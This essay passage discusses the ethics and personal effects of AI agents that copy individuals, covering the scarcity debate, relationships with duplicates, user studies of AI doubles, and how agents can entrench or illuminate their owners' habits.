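If the agent feels nothing, nobody can wrong it, but somebody can use it to wrong its source person. Most such wrongs are familiar. A stranger who copies the agent may expose private messages, and one who makes it insult people damages the source person's reputation. Neither complaint depends on whether the agent is the person, just as a woman can object to someone burning her diary.

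If the mind extends into a person's tools, interfering with them could be a more serious wrong. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes be as grave as interfering with the person. They imagine a twin of Otto whose notebook mistakenly puts the museum on 51st Street, so he believes it is there and walks to the wrong place. On this view, someone who secretly changed Otto's notebook would have changed his beliefs. Chatterjee (2026), in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, argues that the law should treat the unauthorized use of objects that extend a person's mind as an invasion of the mind, akin to coercion or compelled speech, and not merely as a breach of privacy.

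That seems right for a person with memory loss who relies on an agent to find her way home and recognize her visitors. Switching it off without warning would injure her much as a blow to the head might. The claim seems wrong for Allaire, who could lose his double tomorrow and remember everything he knew. How serious the wrong is therefore depends on how much the person relies on the agent, not on how closely it resembles her, so a simple list of names and addresses that someone relies on might deserve more protection than a very close imitation.

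After a person dies, an attack on the agent could be an attack on what remains of her only if she partly survives in it. Karpus and Strasser think that if a replica extends someone's personhood, or even just conveys it to others, she may have a stronger claim to control the data about her psychology than privacy alone would give her. They also note that if a close enough connection makes the agent's acts partly hers, she could share the blame for what it does, even when a stranger built it without asking her. They call this "rather repugnant" and suggest that a causal connection may not be enough for responsibility. If it is not enough for blame, it is probably not enough for credit either, and a composer's heirs would need a basis other than psychological connection to claim new music that a machine writes in his style.

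## How the agent affects the person it copies

An agent can change the life of the person it copies even if it works as she intended and nobody misuses it. Clients may stop paying for her time, friends may tire of hearing from the agent, and it may change how she sees herself.

### Scarcity and value

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who proposed the permissibility principle for digital duplicates, ask in *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024) whether such copies make people less valuable. The worry rests on a short argument:

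1. A person's scarcity adds to the value of that person's life, or of parts of it.
2. A digital duplicate makes the person less scarce.
3. So a duplicate makes the person less valuable.

Danaher and Nyholm find the argument plausible at first sight, but they have doubts about both premises.

The first premise reflects a common view among ethicists. A father's evening at his daughter's concert means something partly because he could have spent it elsewhere and will not get it back. Danaher and Nyholm also take seriously the opposite view, that scarcity is a tragedy that limits a person's value. For example, a surgeon who can treat only one patient at a time would do more good if she could treat ten. Being like someone else doesn't seem to lower a person's worth either, since parents don't value a child less for having an identical twin.

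The second premise depends on what scarcity means. Danaher and Nyholm call people instrumentally scarce because nobody can serve many goals at once, or an unlimited number over time. They call people intrinsically scarce because each person's identity and experiences are unique. Even a conjoined twin who shared many of your experiences, but had a separate brain, could not replace you if you died. A duplicate can partly reduce instrumental scarcity, but it does not reduce intrinsic scarcity and may even increase it.

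The general argument therefore fails, because a duplicate reduces only the scarcity that limits a person's usefulness, and being useful to more people is normally a gain. A person can still lose in particular cases. Suppose a consultant sells 80 hours a month at $300 and earns $24,000. If half her clients leave for her double and 400 people subscribe to it at $30 a month, she earns the same for half the work. If only 100 people subscribe, she earns $9,000 a month less. Kevin Esherick told Meier that a limitless supply of new images reduces the weight of any one image, and even of a whole body of work. An artist could lose a good deal this way, though the work would lose value, not the artist.

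Lundgren (2024), in *There is No Scarcity Problem*, concludes that the thesis has no support. One reason to agree is that a thing becomes less scarce only when there is more of it, and an agent modelled on Jeremy Allaire is not a second Allaire. But the agent's work can still reduce his instrumental scarcity even if the work isn't his, just as an author reaches more readers through a book without the book being the author. Nyholm (2024), in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*, replies to his critics and describes the question as one about people both "as unique individuals and as scarce resources". The threat applies mainly to people as resources.

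### Relationships with the copy

In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) point out that Danaher and Nyholm sometimes treat intrinsic scarcity as being one of a kind and sometimes as having a particular point of view. They add a third kind, relational scarcity, meaning the limits on how many relationships a person can keep up and how deep those can be. A duplicate lets more people deal with some version of the person, but it can't directly deepen a friendship, because on their account a relationship has value in itself only if both friends experience it, and usually remember it together. If a man's duplicate chats with his friend Eve, he may not know what they talked about, and Eve is talking to an imitation of him.

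People seem to notice the difference between a person and their copy. Evan Ratliff's voice clone also called his family, friends and colleagues, and Science News Explores' *Want your own AI double?* reports that it amused some of them but more often frustrated or annoyed them. His children were not bothered and asked when they could have their own. The Harvard students who preferred to meet Lou Shipley rather than his double also fit the idea that a copy can make the original more sought after.

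But that preference may not last. A colleague who has worked with a manager's double every day for two years shares a history with the double but almost none with the manager. If the double helped her through a difficult project, she could reasonably come to prefer it. Lange, in *Digital Duplicates and Collective Scarcity*, raises a similar problem for groups. A board could use duplicates of absent members to keep making decisions, but doing so too often may weaken the trust and collaboration that make it a good board.

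### What people feared in 2023

Patrick Lee, Ning Ma, Ig-Jae Kim and Dongwook Yoon published an early study of how people feel about the possibility of being cloned by AI (UBC Computer Science, *AI cloning*, 2023). According to their summary in The Conversation, *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*, they gave 20 participants of various ages and backgrounds eight speculative scenarios and asked them how they felt and how the clones might affect their relationships and their view of themselves.

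The researchers named three fears. Doppelgänger-phobia is the fear of the clone itself and of its misuse. Participants worried that it could exploit their identity or displace them. Identity fragmentation is the fear that replication would make a person less unique and disturb their sense of being one coherent self. "Living memories" is the fear that a clone of somebody you know might misrepresent them, or that you might become too attached to it, either of which could change your relationship with the real person.

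Nobody in the study met a clone. Scenarios written to explore risks tend to produce worries, and a sample of 20 is too small to show how common they are. The study is useful as a list of what to look for once people have real agents.

### Meeting a copy of oneself

Kim and Yoon later helped to run such a test, reported in *Talking to an AI Mirror* (Shirvani, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Each participant first spent about nine minutes comforting a chatbot that played a friend in need. The researchers used this conversation to make a chatbot that copied how the participant talked and, in one version, how they gave support. Of the 180 participants, 120 then talked with a copy, which spoke as their future self, and 60 talked with a chatbot that had the manner of a generic counsellor. These copies did no work in anyone's place, so they were not model agents, but the experiment is among the closest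 available.

The copies divided people sharply. About 53% found theirs believable, and the rest mostly did not.

| Group | People | Average engagement score |
|---|---|---|
| Generic counsellor | 60 | 23.4 |
| Copy, found believable | 64 | 25.2 |
| Copy, not found believable | 56 | 19.3 |
| All copies | 120 | 22.4 |

Shirvani and colleagues report that the copies raised engagement, but this holds only for people who found them believable. Judging from their figures, the others scored about four points below the counsellor group, and the difference across all participants was not significant. Grouping people by how believable they found the chatbot after using it is a weak method, because someone who enjoys a conversation will probably rate it as both more engaging and more believable. The engagement score measures interest and emotional connection, and doesn't show that anyone's mental health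 improved.

The comments explain some of the disbelief. Several people thought the copy was kinder or wiser than they were, and one found it "difficult to believe that I could be that person". Others stopped believing in the copy when it did not know about events they had lived through. Those who accepted the copy sometimes confided in it, and one participant said they had been more honest with it than with a therapist. Novelty does not seem to explain the reactions, since the 66 people who returned after three months were about as engaged as before. However, people who disliked their copy may have been less likely to return.

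Most newer systems also change the copy on purpose. In *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), participants talked for about seven minutes with an aged version of themselves, presented as text, a voice or an animated avatar. *CyberSelf* (2026) describes a virtual reality double with the user's face and voice, made from about 20 seconds of video and 19 seconds of speech. The user chooses how it should speak and what the conversation should achieve. Such designs may comfort people, but studying them reveals little about how people respond to an accurate copy, faults included.

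Children who met AI doubles of themselves in a game were both scared and amused. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), one middle-school pupil "started freaking out" when the AI used slang, and another was frightened when it guessed, correctly or not, that the pupil liked dinosaurs. The guess seems to have troubled the pupil because nobody had typed it in. Others wanted to play again. The journalist whose agent guessed that he had grown up with dogs was calmer, but he writes in *Scientific American* that the meeting left him feeling "hollow", as if he had met a two-dimensional version of himself.

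### Asking the agent what you think

The journalist also recognised himself in the agent's advice. When he asked what it would tell its past self, it said to embrace uncertainty, which was close to what he had written in his journal the day before. This is weak evidence that the agent had insight into him, because he had recently gone freelance and the advice would suit almost anyone who had. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, which each believed was individual, and they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. A better test would show people advice from their own agent mixed with advice from other people's agents and ask them to pick out their own agent's.

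Freese (2026), in *The proxy self*, describes how people may start to ask a system what they "would" say before they have decided what they want to say. In her view, even an inaccurate agent can influence them if consulting it is easier than working out their own view. An agent that works from an old record and tends to predict that people will not change their minds could lead its owner to keep views she would otherwise have dropped.

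The owner may never find out that her agent's prediction was wrong, because her behaviour can make it come true. Suppose a woman's record shows that she used to spend 80% of her free evenings at jazz concerts and 20% dancing. Her taste has changed, and on her own she would now split them equally. Her agent always suggests jazz. If she follows it on 60% of evenings and chooses jazz on half of the remaining 40%, she still hears jazz on 80% of evenings. Her new record matches the old one, so the agent appears accurate. Only the evenings when she decided for herself show the change. An agent that learns from its owner's choices should therefore record which of them followed its advice, and the owner should write down her own answer before asking the agent.

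In an extreme case, described in *Simulated Self*, the artist Anne-Isabelle de Bokay trained a clone of herself on her social media, her assessment of her own psychology and other people's assessments of her. The clone chose whom she saw, what she wore and what she ate, and it sent messages to her family and friends. She soon found herself repeating the same activity with a very small group of people in a tiny area. She blames the commercial interests behind algorithms, but she made this one herself. A simpler explanation is that a system that keeps choosing the likeliest option will repeat it, even if the person used to vary. She had also agreed to obey the clone, which most owners would not, so her experience illustrates the problem without showing how large it usually is.

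An agent could also make the person it copies more like other people. The neuroscientist Adam Green told Scientific American that AI models fall back towards the average of their training data, and that relying on a few of them could make people more alike. This effect is plausible for agents that copy individuals, since tests found that such agents differ less from one another than the people they are modelled on.

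In *Knowing oneself with and through AI*, Osler (2025) uses "narrative railroading" for the way algorithms can steer the stories people tell about themselves too firmly. She also argues that a more detailed and reliable record isn't always better, because people sometimes need parts of their past to fade before they can see themselves differently. A man who has stopped drinking may not want an agent that keeps bringing up his old jokes about it. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) proposes a different ideal, a clone that changes as the original person would have changed. Nobody has built one, and it would need to predict the changes that current agents fail to predict.

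### Free time and a second look

Agents may also benefit their owners. Voinea and colleagues suggest that a duplicate could take over routine conversations, leaving its owner more time and attention for the people who matter most. In one of their examples, a duplicate keeps a lonely grandparent company between video calls and sends the grandchild a summary. They call this less than ideal but better than some alternatives. That is right as long as the calls continue, but the summary could make the next call feel less necessary. An employer may also fill the time an agent saves with more work.

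Esherick's experience is mixed. He began his year without making art partly to learn how it feels when a machine displaces one's skills, as happened to the best chess and Go players. He is frustrated at not acting on his own ideas, but this comes from his promise not to make art, and he would probably feel it without an agent. The agent has surprised him and, unexpectedly, gratified him. Carson and colleagues found that people felt less of their love in work they had made with AI, but Esherick has learned that he isn't "that precious" about the labour as long as strong ideas come into the world. He sometimes thinks he could leave art to the agent altogether, and says he wants to do other things with his life. He chose this arrangement and can end it, whereas a worker whose employer copied her might feel only the displacement.

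An agent can also help people examine themselves without claiming to know them better than they do. In *InnerPond* (2026), participants created about 11 agents each, each for a different part of themselves. One woman found her weaknesses easier to examine, and judged herself less, when an agent described them. One man had to face contradictions he would normally have dismissed. Because the agents disagreed with one another, participants had no single copy to obey. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI rewrote people's negative thoughts. They recognized themselves in the new version if it fitted their values and felt attainable. Otherwise they treated the AI as somebody else and began to judge its intentions.

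This kind of help is probably most useful for habits, because people often misjudge how they spend their time. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) describes a system that could show its user recurring problems, or a schedule that has gradually moved away from her stated goals, much as Ryan Seslow's files showed that he kept abandoning the same project. The paper also warns against treating predicted behaviour as something the user wants, because this could strengthen habits she is trying to break. If her calendar shows that she has cancelled dinner with her sister six times since spring, a good agent would show her the six dates rather than cancel the seventh dinner for her.
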